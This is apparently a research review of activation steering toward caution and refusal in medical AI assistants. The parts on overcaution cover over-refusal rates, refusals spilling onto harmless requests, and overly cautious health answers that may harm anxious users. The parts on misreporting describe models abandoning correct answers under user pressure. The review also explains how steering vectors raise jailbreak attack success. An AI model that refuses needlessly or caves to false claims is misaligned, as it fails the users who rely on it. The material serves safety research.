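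Llama 3.1 8B showed a milder version of the same pattern. Clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80%, and refusals of safe ones from 3% to 12%. MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%, and GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%. Here d′ barely changed, from 2.1 to 2.0. The paper also reports that refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 8% to 60.65%, but it gives the same 60.65% for GSM8K accuracy after clamping, so one of the two may be a copying error.

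O'Brien's team steered on every prompt, using one feature at a time from a fairly small autoencoder. They suggested trying larger autoencoders and steering only on prompts that need it. Conditional steering has since avoided much of the damage. AlphaSteer, published in 2025, made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more jailbreak prompts without lowering its GSM8K score. The 2024 losses are good evidence against clamping a feature on every prompt, but they do not show that all steering towards refusal harms performance this much.

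### Steering in both directions

*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, AAAI 2025) sets the direction of steering separately for each prompt. It computes a refusal vector as the difference in means between 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, then adds the vector in the middle layers if a prompt looks harmful and subtracts it if the prompt looks harmless.

To decide whether a prompt is harmful, the method appends an agreeable opening such as "Sure" to it and measures how the last-token activation changes. It treats the prompt as harmless if the cosine similarity between this change and the average change for known harmful prompts is below a threshold.

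On Llama 2 7B Chat, refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 58.0% to 9.2%, while refusals of unsafe ones fell from 100% to 93.5%. On OKTest, a set of 300 safe questions that contain harmful-sounding words, refusals fell from 53.7% to 0.3%. On Vicuna 7B, refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 20.8% to 5.6%, while refusals of a separate set of 100 malicious questions rose from 76% to 98%. Vicuna's d′, calculated from its XSTest refusal rates, rose from 2.0 to 2.7 with steering. Clamping, which has no equivalent of the "Sure" test, had lowered d′ on Phi-3 Mini.

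These results come from an easier starting point than the company's. Llama 2 was refusing more than half of the safe XSTest prompts, so it had plenty of room to improve, whereas the company's medical assistant answers too freely. Cao and colleagues also only had to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is easier than separating a patient's question from a student's. The company would have no reason to subtract caution on the exam question, because leaving the activations alone is safer.

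### Evasive answers from a truthfulness vector

A vector that wasn't built to cause refusals can still make answers less useful. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) steered six open models towards truthfulness and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One judge model rated whether each answer was true, and another rated whether it was informative. The second rating matters because "I have no comment" counts as true.

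The researchers compared their method, IDEEA, with several older ones, including inference-time intervention (ITI). ITI adds a fixed difference in means to selected attention heads, the parallel units within the attention step. IDEEA keeps several directions per head. It sorts the activations for true and false answers into two to six clusters each, pairs every false cluster with a true one, and takes the difference within each pair as a direction. While the model runs, the better of IDEEA's two versions uses the direction that best aligns with the current activation.

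The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. The last two columns split the uninformative answers into refusals and the rest.

| Method | True | Informative | Refusals | Other uninformative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% | 0.5% |
| ITI | 95.7% | 54.9% | 30.6% | 14.5% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 92.4% | 83.0% | 15.4% | 1.6% |
| IDEEA | 92.9% | 84.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |

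ITI lowered the refusal rate by about 6 points from the unsteered model's, to 31%, although the paper describes it as pushing the model into refusal and contrasts its rate with IDEEA's 8%. Answers that neither refused nor informed rose from almost none to about one in seven. A medical example might be "People have different views on combining painkillers." Counting only refusals would therefore have shown an improvement even though useful answers became rarer.

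The 8-point drop in informative answers is uncertain, because ITI's results typically varied by about 7 points between test splits. On three of the other five models, ITI made answers more informative, including a rise from 73% to 91% on Gemma 2 9B.

Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers come in several kinds, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single average direction pushes a model towards the kind the model produces most readily. They present this as speculation, and the evidence in their table is mixed. Contrastive activation addition also uses one fixed direction, but it more than halved the refusals on Llama 2.

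### A refusal vector on unrelated requests

Wang and colleagues (a different group from the IDEEA team) tested *AutoLexSteer* directly for spillover. They built a refusal vector for Llama 3.1 8B from pairs of word lists. One list in each pair suggested refusing, and the other suggested complying, explaining or role-playing. They tested the vector on 120 harmful requests and 100 requests that gave no reason to refuse, such as "Draft a short resignation letter for me." A judge model scored each reply from 0 (no refusal) to 2 (a clear, fluent refusal).

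| Method | Harmful requests | Unrelated requests | Rise in perplexity on unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | – |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.36 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Clue-list vector | 1.66 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The averages give only a range for the share of unrelated requests that the model refused. An average of 0.28 could mean that 14% of replies were clear refusals, or that 28% were partial ones. For contrastive activation addition, the range is 29% to 58%. The clue-list vector had a stronger effect on harmful requests and spilled over less, so weaker steering does not explain its smaller spillover. Even so, an assistant that at least partly refused about a quarter of unrelated requests, such as requests for resignation letters, would be hard to sell.

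Perplexity hardly rose, because a polite refusal is fluent text. A company that relied on perplexity to detect spillover would miss this kind.

The team also built a vector that pushed the model from flattery towards honesty. On opinions that gave no reason to object, such as that regular exercise is good for cardiovascular health, the disagreement score rose from 0.12 to 0.30, and to 0.62 with contrastive activation addition. A caution vector meant to help an assistant resist pressure from users could similarly make it dispute correct medical beliefs.

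The researchers call these results preliminary. The unrelated prompts were also an easy case, because a letter of resignation has little in common with a harmful request. A hospital story would be a harder case for steering toward caution on medical questions, because it has a lot in common with them.

### The case that over-caution harms patients

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that overly careful health answers can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). These users may repeatedly seek reassurance or check themselves for symptoms, and an answer that dwells on a remote danger can reinforce the habit. Possible physical harms include unnecessary tests, avoiding clinics for fear of contamination, and skin damage from excessive washing.

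The researchers wrote 21 questions based on the worries of two team members who have or have had OCD. In August 2025, they put the questions to the public versions of ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model. One researcher labelled the replies without seeing which model wrote each.

| Label | Gemini | ChatGPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests an unnecessary medical visit | 52% | 19% | 0% |
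| Acknowledges that the risk is low | 62% | 95% | 100% |
| Refuses and refers the user to a professional | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Offers help with anxiety | 0% | 24% | 24% |

In one question, a user isn't sure whether a dog that passed close by touched them and asks about rabies. Gemini advised treating any area exposed to saliva and contacting medical authorities right away. In another question, not included in the scores, a user reports a small, deep wound from a "softball bat" and asks about rabies. Gemini and Qwen usually recommended immediate medical attention, apparently because they interpreted "bat" as the animal. XSTest tests for the same kind of mistake, but with violent vocabulary instead of medical vocabulary.

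The sample is too small to rank the models precisely. With 21 questions, the margin of error on Gemini's 52% is about 20 points. A second rater labelled ten of the replies, and agreement was only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.53 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). No clinician judged which visits were unnecessary. The study rated replies and did not follow patients, so its claim of harm rests on argument and on earlier research into OCD and online symptom checking.

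Guo and colleagues answer the objection that anxious people should not ask chatbots for reassurance. They accept it as clinical advice but point out that many people have no diagnosis. Two studies they cite found average delays of about 5 and 13 years between the first symptoms of OCD and its diagnosis. Anxious users would also be more than a small minority if chatbots attract the same people as symptom checkers and online health searches, where Guo and colleagues estimate that 30% to 50% of users have health anxiety.

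In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user had told the assistant that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. It replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found this infantilising and no longer felt that the assistant was on his side. Another user said that after a refusal he felt nobody could help him, and a third switched to a different chatbot.

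Some users found gentler refusals that redirected them to another topic as distancing as a flat "I can't help with that". One preferred the flat version because she could at least recognise it. Methods such as ALTSTEER, which follow a refusal with an alternative, may therefore score better with a judge model even when users don't find the response any better.

### When a refusal or referral is the better reply

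The professionals in the same study generally supported referring people in crisis to human care. They reasoned that nobody can predict how a vulnerable person will take a model's answer, so the principle of doing no harm favours referral. One said that giving only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them", but the professionals judged the risks of letting a model handle a crisis to be greater. One user had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought the advice had been right, though he also noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital.

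The law can also require a cautious response. California's Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, regardless of how a company thinks the referral affects the conversation.

The survey does not clearly support either side. Participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, where 4 is neutral. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64, with wide variation in both groups. Across all participants, the average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects. The examples came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so a more typical set might have scored higher. Tang and colleagues aimed to describe how people experience refusals, not to count how many do harm.

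The case for referral is strongest when the right answer depends on facts the model cannot check or when a mistake could be fatal. Both are true of the warfarin question, where a referral does little harm if the warning comes first, but neither is true of the remark about alcohol and age. The evidence that over-caution does harm comes from rated replies and personal accounts, while the evidence for referral comes from professional judgement. Neither study measured what happened to patients after more or less cautious answers, so the company cannot use them to calculate how many needless referrals would be worth one prevented bleed.

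Guo's team and the professionals agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Guo's team want a model to judge the actual risk and notice signs of anxiety, rather than reassure everyone. They treat direct reassurance as neutral because it can slow recovery from OCD. The professionals described a similar approach in their own practice. When a client mentions suicide, one of them asks about a plan, the means to carry it out and earlier attempts, and becomes more concerned with each "yes".

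A constant caution vector does the opposite, since it applies the same push to every question. Guo and colleagues compare over-caution to a test that separates cases poorly, so its designers lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms. O'Brien's clamped feature behaved this way. The company could counter some of this by including contrast pairs about low-risk worries, where the careful answer is that the danger is close to zero and the careless one raises an alarm. If every careful example warns of a danger, the vector will probably push the answer about the passing dog towards the one Gemini gave.

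## Effects on honesty and other safety behaviour

A caution vector could make the medical assistant more flattering, less truthful or easier to talk into harmful replies, even if it leaves the assistant's knowledge intact. Researchers use the term entanglement for cases where an intervention aimed at one behaviour also changes others.

### Overlapping directions

Suppose that refusal has a direction r in activation space and that a developer steers with a vector v, both of length 1. The angle θ between them determines how far v moves an activation along r:

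v · r = cos θ

If the steering vector v is at 60 degrees to the refusal direction r, their cosine similarity is 0.5, so v's component along r is half its length. In two dimensions, r could be (1, 0) and v (0.5, 0.87). Steering at strength 4 then adds about (2, 3.5) to the activation, which moves it 2 units towards refusal even if the developer wanted something else. A vector at 120 degrees, (−0.5, 0.87), moves it 2 units away from refusal at the same strength. A smaller overlap can cause an equal shift if the steering is stronger, since a cosine similarity of 0.1 at strength 20 also moves the activation 2 units.

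If a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, some of those features must overlap. For example, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other in two dimensions, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) favour this explanation, known as superposition, but present it as a hypothesis they did not test.

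The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction r applies only at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers are non-linear, so even a vector perpendicular to r can change refusal.

### Five aims and their side effects

Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards five aims, one at a time: less refusal, fewer contradictions of a supplied text, fewer unsupported factual claims, less agreement with toxic statements about social groups, and less stereotyping. They used five steering methods, including difference in means and principal components.

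After each intervention, they measured the behaviours they had not targeted. The tests of honesty covered common misconceptions and whether the model quietly changed a user's meaning when asked to rephrase an opinion. The tests of social behaviour covered flattery, favouring a company's products, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. Others covered moral judgement, political views and reasoning. The team summarised the unintended changes as

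entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)²)

Here n is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. If one of ten scores moves by 30 points and the rest don't change, the entanglement is 9.5 points, although the average change is 3. The formula also doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, so a model that becomes less flattering can score the same as one that becomes more flattering.

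Social behaviour declined most, by up to 76%. Steering towards less refusal increased flattery and lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%, with a severe drop on Llama and a negligible one on Qwen. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right on one model and 28% to the left on another.

Two vectors with the same aim can have different side effects, so a company cannot infer its own vector's side effects from another team's. On Llama, for example, two methods reduced unsupported claims, but one also reduced contradictions of the supplied text while the other increased them.

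Steering barely affected reasoning, with average entanglement below 2%, which looks better than the losses on GSM8K in other studies. This is probably partly because the researchers limited replies to 64 tokens, with no working shown, and discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

Gating the intervention reduced entanglement but did not remove it. On Llama, even gated steering against contradictions made the model more willing to fulfil harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgement. The gate also worked poorly for bias, opening too often because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to set it. Everyday medical questions may cause the same problem, since they resemble ordinary instructions more than harmful requests do.

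The social results are less precise than the others. Each of those tests had about 110 prompts, and the judge model's agreement with human raters was moderate to good (average kappa 0.71). A change of a few points could be due to chance, but a loss of 76% is far too large for that.

### Overlap with refusal and changes in safety

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether the angle predicts the damage. They used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for nine behaviours, including flattery, openness and hallucination, and deliberately left out refusal. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, both towards and away from each behaviour.

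The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply. On plainly worded requests, steering usually changed it by less than 15 percentage points. On requests written to get past safety training, steering raised it by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. The effect on safety was hard to predict from a behaviour's name. Steering towards flattery generally weakened safety, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems strengthened it.

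The researchers then computed each vector's cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction and compared it with

slope = (success rate at strength 1.5 − success rate at strength −1.5) / 3

A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the model safer. For one type of attack, the correlation between similarity and slope was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the six models. On the sixth, the smallest, it was close to zero, though the expected pattern did appear for plain requests and for another type of attack. On the 32-billion-parameter model, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a slope about 19 points lower per unit of strength, compared with under 4 points on Llama.

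Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. This comparison is imprecise because cosine similarity ignores vector length, and they did not scale the vectors to the same length. Each correlation also uses only nine vectors.

To test whether overlap with the refusal direction causes the changes in safety, the researchers subtracted each steering vector's component along that direction. This reduced the average change by only 15% to 25% on the models larger than 3 billion parameters. The overlap is therefore a good warning sign but explains only part of the effect. The researchers suggest that refusal occupies more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

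Xiong, He and colleagues (February 2026) report in *Steering Externalities* that steering with benign aims unintentionally increases the risk of jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé similarly found that vectors meant to reduce needless refusals weakened resistance to jailbreaks, a failure of robust specificity.

### A 12-point change in MMLU

Li and colleagues also checked whether lost ability could explain the changes in safety. They ran MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, with vectors for three of the nine behaviours at strengths of 1.5 and −1.5. They describe performance as virtually unchanged, with maximum changes typically below 5%, but the percent-correct figures they report are less reassuring.

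| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.5–67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6–33.6 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6 | 51.1–56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3–46.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 42.9–58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 75.0–78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 81.1–81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

The largest change is a 12.3-point rise on Qwen 7B, but steering is unlikely to have added knowledge. The unsteered score of 46.1% is 20 points below the smaller Qwen 3B's, and a later study with the same first author reports 73.0% for the same Qwen 7B model. The marking software may have failed to read many of the unsteered answers, in which case steering could have raised the score just by changing the answers' format.

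Llama's result is more worrying. Its MMLU score fell by 3.6 to 8.5 points under all three vectors and in both directions, which looks like general damage. Gemma's MMLU score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so it cannot show a loss of knowledge. The Qwen models' TriviaQA scores are identical to one decimal place in every condition. This is odd for an intervention that moved MMLU by 12 points, and the steering may not have taken effect in the TriviaQA test. The check supports the claim that general ability is intact for the larger Qwen models, but not for Llama.

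### Separating the safety cost from the vector

If the refusal direction is not quite the right one to subtract, a developer can search for a better one. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, do this by gradient descent. They abbreviate their method to CAST, but it is unrelated to conditional activation steering. It learns a direction u of length 1 and corrects the steering vector:

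v* = v − (u · v)u

The method then scales v* back to the original length of v. In the two-dimensional example, if u were (1, 0), the vector (0.5, 0.87) would become (0, 0.87) and then (0, 1).

Training looks for the u that best preserves refusal of harmful requests, within two limits. The corrected vector must keep nearly the same effect on the target behaviour, and it must not raise the probability of refusing harmless prompts. The loss is

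loss = safety loss + λₑ(effect loss − εₑ) + λ_f(false-refusal loss − ε_f)

Each ε is the maximum change allowed. Each λ grows while the change exceeds its limit and shrinks while it stays within it, so the developer doesn't have to set these weights by hand.

The team corrected vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. Each cell in the table gives the average attack success rate at strength 1 across these behaviours and seven test conditions, followed by the rate in the worst single case.

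| Setting | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5%, 43.5% | 9.0%, 20.6% | 1.5%, 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0%, 63.5% | 26.8%, 59.5% | 12.5%, 51.2% |
| Refusal direction subtracted | 33.6%, 61.4% | 18.8%, 35.9% | 10.8%, 51.4% |
| Learned direction subtracted | 15.7%, 29.5% | 7.5%, 20.3% | 2.3%, 8.3% |

The learned correction removed nearly all the added risk, including under three types of attack that were absent from training. The corrected vectors had 105% of the original intended effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. The added risk therefore seems largely separable from the behaviour that the developer wants.

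The correction was less complete at higher strengths. Li and Kasneci report that success rates stayed within 5 points of the unsteered level across all their settings, but that figure is an average over the three behaviours. On Llama at strength 1.5, the corrected vector for accepting correction still left one rate 12.5 points above the unsteered level, down from 47.2 points with the original vector. The correction also did not reduce the loss in reasoning performance. At strength 1, the original vectors lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2.

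Before correction, even a vector for shorter replies raised the average success rate on Qwen2.5-7B by 8 points. A company that steers only the style of its medical answers should therefore test safety too. It would also need to learn a separate correction for each vector, which took about 90 minutes on one processor for the smaller models. Subtracting the average of the directions learned for three behaviours from a flattery vector reduced the added risk only from 10.6 to 4.7 points, whereas a correction learned for that vector brought the rate below the unsteered level.

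### When caution overlaps with refusal

A caution vector may point towards refusal. If it were at 60 degrees to the refusal direction, it would probably make the assistant harder to jailbreak and also more likely to refuse harmless questions. Li and colleagues saw both effects with a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which happened to align with refusal. Attack success fell, and over-refusal rose sharply on the Qwen models.

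The overlap could also have the opposite sign. Suppose the company pairs full answers that include a bleeding warning with flat refusals. Subtracting the refusal activations from the warning activations then gives a vector that points away from refusal. Steering with it might improve the answer about warfarin but also make the assistant more willing to help someone misuse a prescription drug. If the company replaces the refusals with answers that lack a warning, this cause disappears, but it should still measure the angle between the vector and the refusal direction.

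None of the three studies steered with a caution vector. Siu and colleagues left out steering towards refusal because, they argue, it is known to make models refuse everything, and their models already fulfilled fewer than 5% of harmful requests, which left little room for improvement. The first reason is overstated for moderate steering, since AlphaSteer raised refusals of jailbreak prompts while still answering most safe ones. The second is about the benefit of more refusal, not its side effects. It therefore remains unknown whether steering towards refusal changes flattery, moral judgement or truthfulness.

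The other two studies come closer because they steered in both positive and negative directions, but neither covered the broad set of social and moral behaviours in *SteeringSafety*. Their results differ on whether reversing a vector also reverses its side effects. Li and colleagues found that it roughly reversed the effect on safety, but Li and Kasneci found that steering Llama-3.1-8B in either direction could weaken safety. Compared with no steering, a strength of −1.5 raised the success rate of one type of attack by 23.6 points, and a strength of 1.5 raised it by 29.9 points. The company therefore cannot assume that steering towards more refusal will have the opposite side effects to steering towards less.

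The learned correction would also need a different objective. The current one rewards stronger refusal of harmful requests, which a caution vector that overlaps with refusal may already produce. For such a vector, the company would want to minimise needless refusals while limiting any loss of safety. Training would also have to preserve the warning. On one Llama vector, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 13 points over the unsteered model, and dropping both limits raised them by 50.

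A gate limits the problem to prompts that activate the vector, but some of those will be harmful medical requests. The company should test such requests in both plain and disguised wording with the vector active. It should also test whether the assistant sticks to a correct answer about warfarin when the user insists that ibuprofen is safe to take with it.

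## Medical experiments and their measured costs

Several experiments published in 2026 steered models on medical text and recorded some of the side effects. They changed four behaviours: keeping to a patient's record when a user disputes it, resisting a wrong hint in an exam question, engaging with people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and flagging urgent cases. Only the last is close to the company's aim of adding a bleeding warning to the warfarin answer.

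### Keeping to the patient's record

In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (August 2026), Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues steered MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small Google model trained for medicine, and Gemma-3-12B, a general one. They wanted to reduce sycophancy and hallucination in answers about patient records. Sycophancy here means dropping a correct answer because the user pushes back, and hallucination means stating something the record does not support. In one example, a user insists that a test result was 6.2 mmol/L when the record gives 4.2. The unsteered model agrees and recommends calcium gluconate, while the steered model keeps to 4.2 and replies that the drug is not indicated.

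Each contrast pair contains one record, one question and two endings. In the published example, the record lists an allergy to Percocet, and the question is whether it supports an allergy to naproxen. One ending answers no and cites the Percocet allergy, while the other tells the user they are right about naproxen. The team wrote 200 such pairs for each fault and used 140 to build the vectors, 20 to tune the strength and 40 for testing.

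The vectors act on individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. The researchers trained a small probe on each head's output to distinguish the two endings. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes for hallucination and the top 24 for sycophancy, then kept only those whose removal weakened the behaviour. For each remaining head, the steering vector is the difference in mean output between the two kinds of ending, scaled to length 1.

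Two detectors serve as gates. They read the user's latest message, and each gives a number between 0 and 1, one for a false claim and the other for pressure. The push on each head is

h′ = h + α s ρ(t) σ v

Here h is the head's output for the newest token, α is the steering strength, s is the detector's reading, σ is how much that head's output normally varies, and v is the head's vector. The factor ρ(t) shrinks after the first few tokens, so steering mainly shapes the opening of the reply. If α is 6 and σ is 0.5, a reading of 0.78 gives a push of 6 × 0.78 × 0.5, or 2.3, on the first token, while a reading of 0.02 gives 0.06. If ρ later falls to 0.1, the larger push shrinks to 0.23.

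This design would partly suit the warfarin question, because a reply that opens with "Yes" is hard to correct later. But a bleeding warning in the third sentence would come after most of the steering had faded.

### Results under pressure

Tripathi and colleagues tested both models on 200 discharge summaries that they had not used to build the vectors. For each summary they ran three sequences, one aimed at each fault and one aimed at both. Each sequence began with a neutral question, such as which hospital service the record lists for the patient. The user then pushed a wrong answer four times, first by contradicting the model, then by claiming to have checked the record, then claiming to have checked it repeatedly, and finally by citing a doctor named in the record.

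| Model | Held out longer with steering | Gave in sooner with steering | Other sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 551 | 12 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 487 | 48 | 65 |

Without steering, the 4B model gave in during 570 of its 600 sequences, so the improvement is very large. But "held out longer" is a generous measure, since it includes cases where a model gave in at the fourth push instead of the first. In most of the sequences in the last column, neither version gave in.

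A smaller comparison on ten records gives absolute scores from 0 (the model always gives in) to 1 (it never gives in). At the hardest of five pressure levels, both models scored 0 without steering and between 0.8 and 1.0 with it. Four proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored at least 0.8 at that level without steering. The method is therefore most useful to a company that runs a small open model.

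The 48 setbacks on Gemma showed some pattern. The researchers measured how closely each prompt's activations resembled those for related behaviours, such as speculation and overclaiming. A linear classifier using these measurements separated setbacks from successes with an AUROC of 0.72. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random setback as more likely to be a setback than a random success, so 0.5 is chance. This separation is too weak to predict individual failures, but it suggests that steering disturbed more than the two intended behaviours.

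### What the gated method cost

To check whether steering harmed ordinary answers, the team gave each model 625 clinical prompts with and without it. The hallucination gate opened on about 4% of normal questions and the sycophancy gate on about 2%. The steered and unsteered replies were nearly identical on average, with similarity in meaning of 0.997 and word overlap of about 0.985, where 1 is a perfect match.

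Those averages mostly describe replies that the steering barely touched. If the gates opened on 6% of prompts and the other replies did not change at all, the word overlap among the steered replies would be only

1 − 0.015 / 0.06 = 0.75

The change could be harmless rewording, but a wrong dose also changes very few words. The set also included 25 requests for correction (4% of the prompts) that the researchers expected to open a gate, so the gates may have opened even less often on plain questions.

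A model that resists pressure might also resist legitimate correction. The test for this used 100 conversations, each with a planted wrong answer followed by a request to check the record again. Gemma never rejected the request's premise. MedGemma twice rejected information that the record supported, and with 100 cases its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 7%. MedGemma's hallucination detector averaged 0.993 on these legitimate requests, almost the maximum, so it evidently responded to the user saying "you are wrong" whether or not the user was right.

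The two controls also interfered with each other in the larger model. The researchers switched on one control at a time and scored how well it improved the behaviour it targeted without affecting the other. MedGemma scored 79% and Gemma 50%. Gemma's two sets of heads hardly overlapped, with a separation score of 86%, so choosing different heads for two behaviours does not guarantee that steering one will leave the other unchanged.

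Running MedGemma with steering took 1.85 times the usual resources, compared with 1.03 times for Gemma. The detectors and the changes to the heads both add work during generation, and the increase is reportedly more noticeable in longer or more heavily pressured conversations.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judged all the replies. Three researchers in healthcare AI also compared 18 pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on every pair, and the judge made the same 18 choices. But the judge gave its maximum confidence in 94% of cases, while the researchers' average confidence reached the maximum in only 17%. The judge's confidence would therefore be little help in finding doubtful replies for a person to review.

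The study's largest gap is that it reports no results on MMLU, GSM8K or any other general reasoning benchmark. All the preservation prompts were clinical questions, and the closest thing to a knowledge test was a set of 20 medical questions used to tune the steering strength. Performance on the algebra problem would probably not suffer as long as both detectors read close to zero. The effect is less clear if a student writes "No, check your working" or a novelist writes "Change the ending", since both resemble the pressure that opens the gate.

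### Wrong hints in exam questions

Steering against user pressure can have much larger side effects when no gate limits it. *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* (Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, 2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 1,273 questions from the United States medical licensing exam, with and without a false hint that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. In 135 cases the model answered correctly without the hint but chose the suggested answer with it.

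The steering vector was the average activation with the hint minus the average without it. Subtracting this vector while the model ran had almost no effect before layer 20. At layer 29, with a strength of 2, it restored 21.9% of the swayed answers. When no hint was present, the steered model kept 91.2% of its correct answers and lost the other 8.8%.

The researchers suspected that the average had blended two different patterns. They sorted the individual differences into two clusters, built a vector for each, and applied whichever matched the prompt. This restored 29.2% of the swayed answers, but the model kept only 73.0% of its correct answers. The clusters differed slightly in sentence length, which the researchers interpret as a difference in case complexity.

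None of the four percentages matches a whole number of cases out of 135. All four fit 137, which would give these counts:

| Method | Swayed answers restored | Correct answers lost without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | 30 | 12 |
| Two clustered vectors | 40 | 37 |

On that reading, the second method gained ten more answers and lost 25 more. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz call the loss a critical barrier to clinical use.

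The loss may be smaller on other questions. The matching denominators suggest that the researchers measured retention on the swayed cases. If so, these were questions on which the model was easily swayed and perhaps less certain. But in practice the single vector could still lose more answers than it restores. It restored about 30 across all 1,273 questions, and losing just 3% of answers to the same questions without hints would mean losing 38. A gate that applied the vector only when it detected a hint could avoid most of that loss.

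The study describes no held-out set, so the vector may work less well on new questions. It also doesn't compare steering with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the hint. The model answered with a single letter, so the study doesn't show whether its written explanations improved or got worse. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz did not test correct hints, and they warn that a model steered to trust its own knowledge could override a doctor who is right.

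The researchers first tried a more selective method, suppressing the sparse-autoencoder features that changed most when they added the hint. This restored no answers. The overall direction of the change stayed much the same from layer 26 to layer 35, but the features that made it up kept changing, with an overlap of only 33% between layers 26 and 27. Suppressing a few features at one layer may therefore have left the rest of the signal intact.

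### Replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) steered two models both towards and away from refusal on social-media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The models were Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and Llama-3.1-8B, which refused such posts most often among the eight models they evaluated. The company might expect steering towards refusal to make a model safer in a crisis, or steering away from it to make the model kinder.

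The refusal direction was built from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, none of which mentioned suicide or self-harm. It still predicted which disclosures the models would refuse. For explicit refusals, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.90 on Phi and 0.88 to 0.93 on Llama, depending on the dataset. The models therefore appear to use some of the same mechanisms to refuse people in distress as to refuse people who want to cause harm.

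The team also wrote a response protocol with clinicians and put it in the prompt. Under the protocol, a model responding to a crisis should state its concern, acknowledge the person's distress, give emergency and helpline numbers, encourage contact with someone they trust, and ask whether the person is safe. It should not offer coping exercises or general advice.

This guidance lowered the activations' position along the refusal direction. The shift was about two to four standard deviations on Phi and 0.9 to 2.8 on Llama. To find out whether the shift explained the change in replies, the researchers measured its average size, g, and made two opposite interventions:

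without guidance: h′ = h − g d

with guidance: h′ = h + g d

Here d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The first formula imitates the shift without the protocol in the prompt, and the second cancels the shift with the protocol present. For comparison, the team also removed the refusal direction entirely.

A judge model, GPT-5-nano, classified each reply as a refusal or not. Refusals included replies that referred the person to someone else or offered only generic sympathy. The model also checked each reply for 29 faults, such as overlooking signs of suicide risk or giving inaccurate information about a helpline. Replies with at least one fault counted as risky. Each cell below gives the refusal rate and then the share of risky replies, for replies to Reddit posts.

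| Setting | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.3%, 44.7% | 34.0%, 48.2% |
| No guidance, shift imitated | 15.2%, 57.4% | 14.9%, 57.5% |
| No guidance, refusal direction removed | 18.6%, 71.4% | 0.3%, 71.9% |
| Guidance | 1.7%, 2.9% | 0.5%, 2.8% |
| Guidance, shift cancelled | 10.5%, 3.7% | 0.5%, 2.1% |

These posts overrepresent refusals, because the researchers took every post that a model had refused and added an equal number that it had answered. When they generated the replies again, the models refused about a third of the posts instead of half, so chance probably plays a large part in whether a person gets a refusal.

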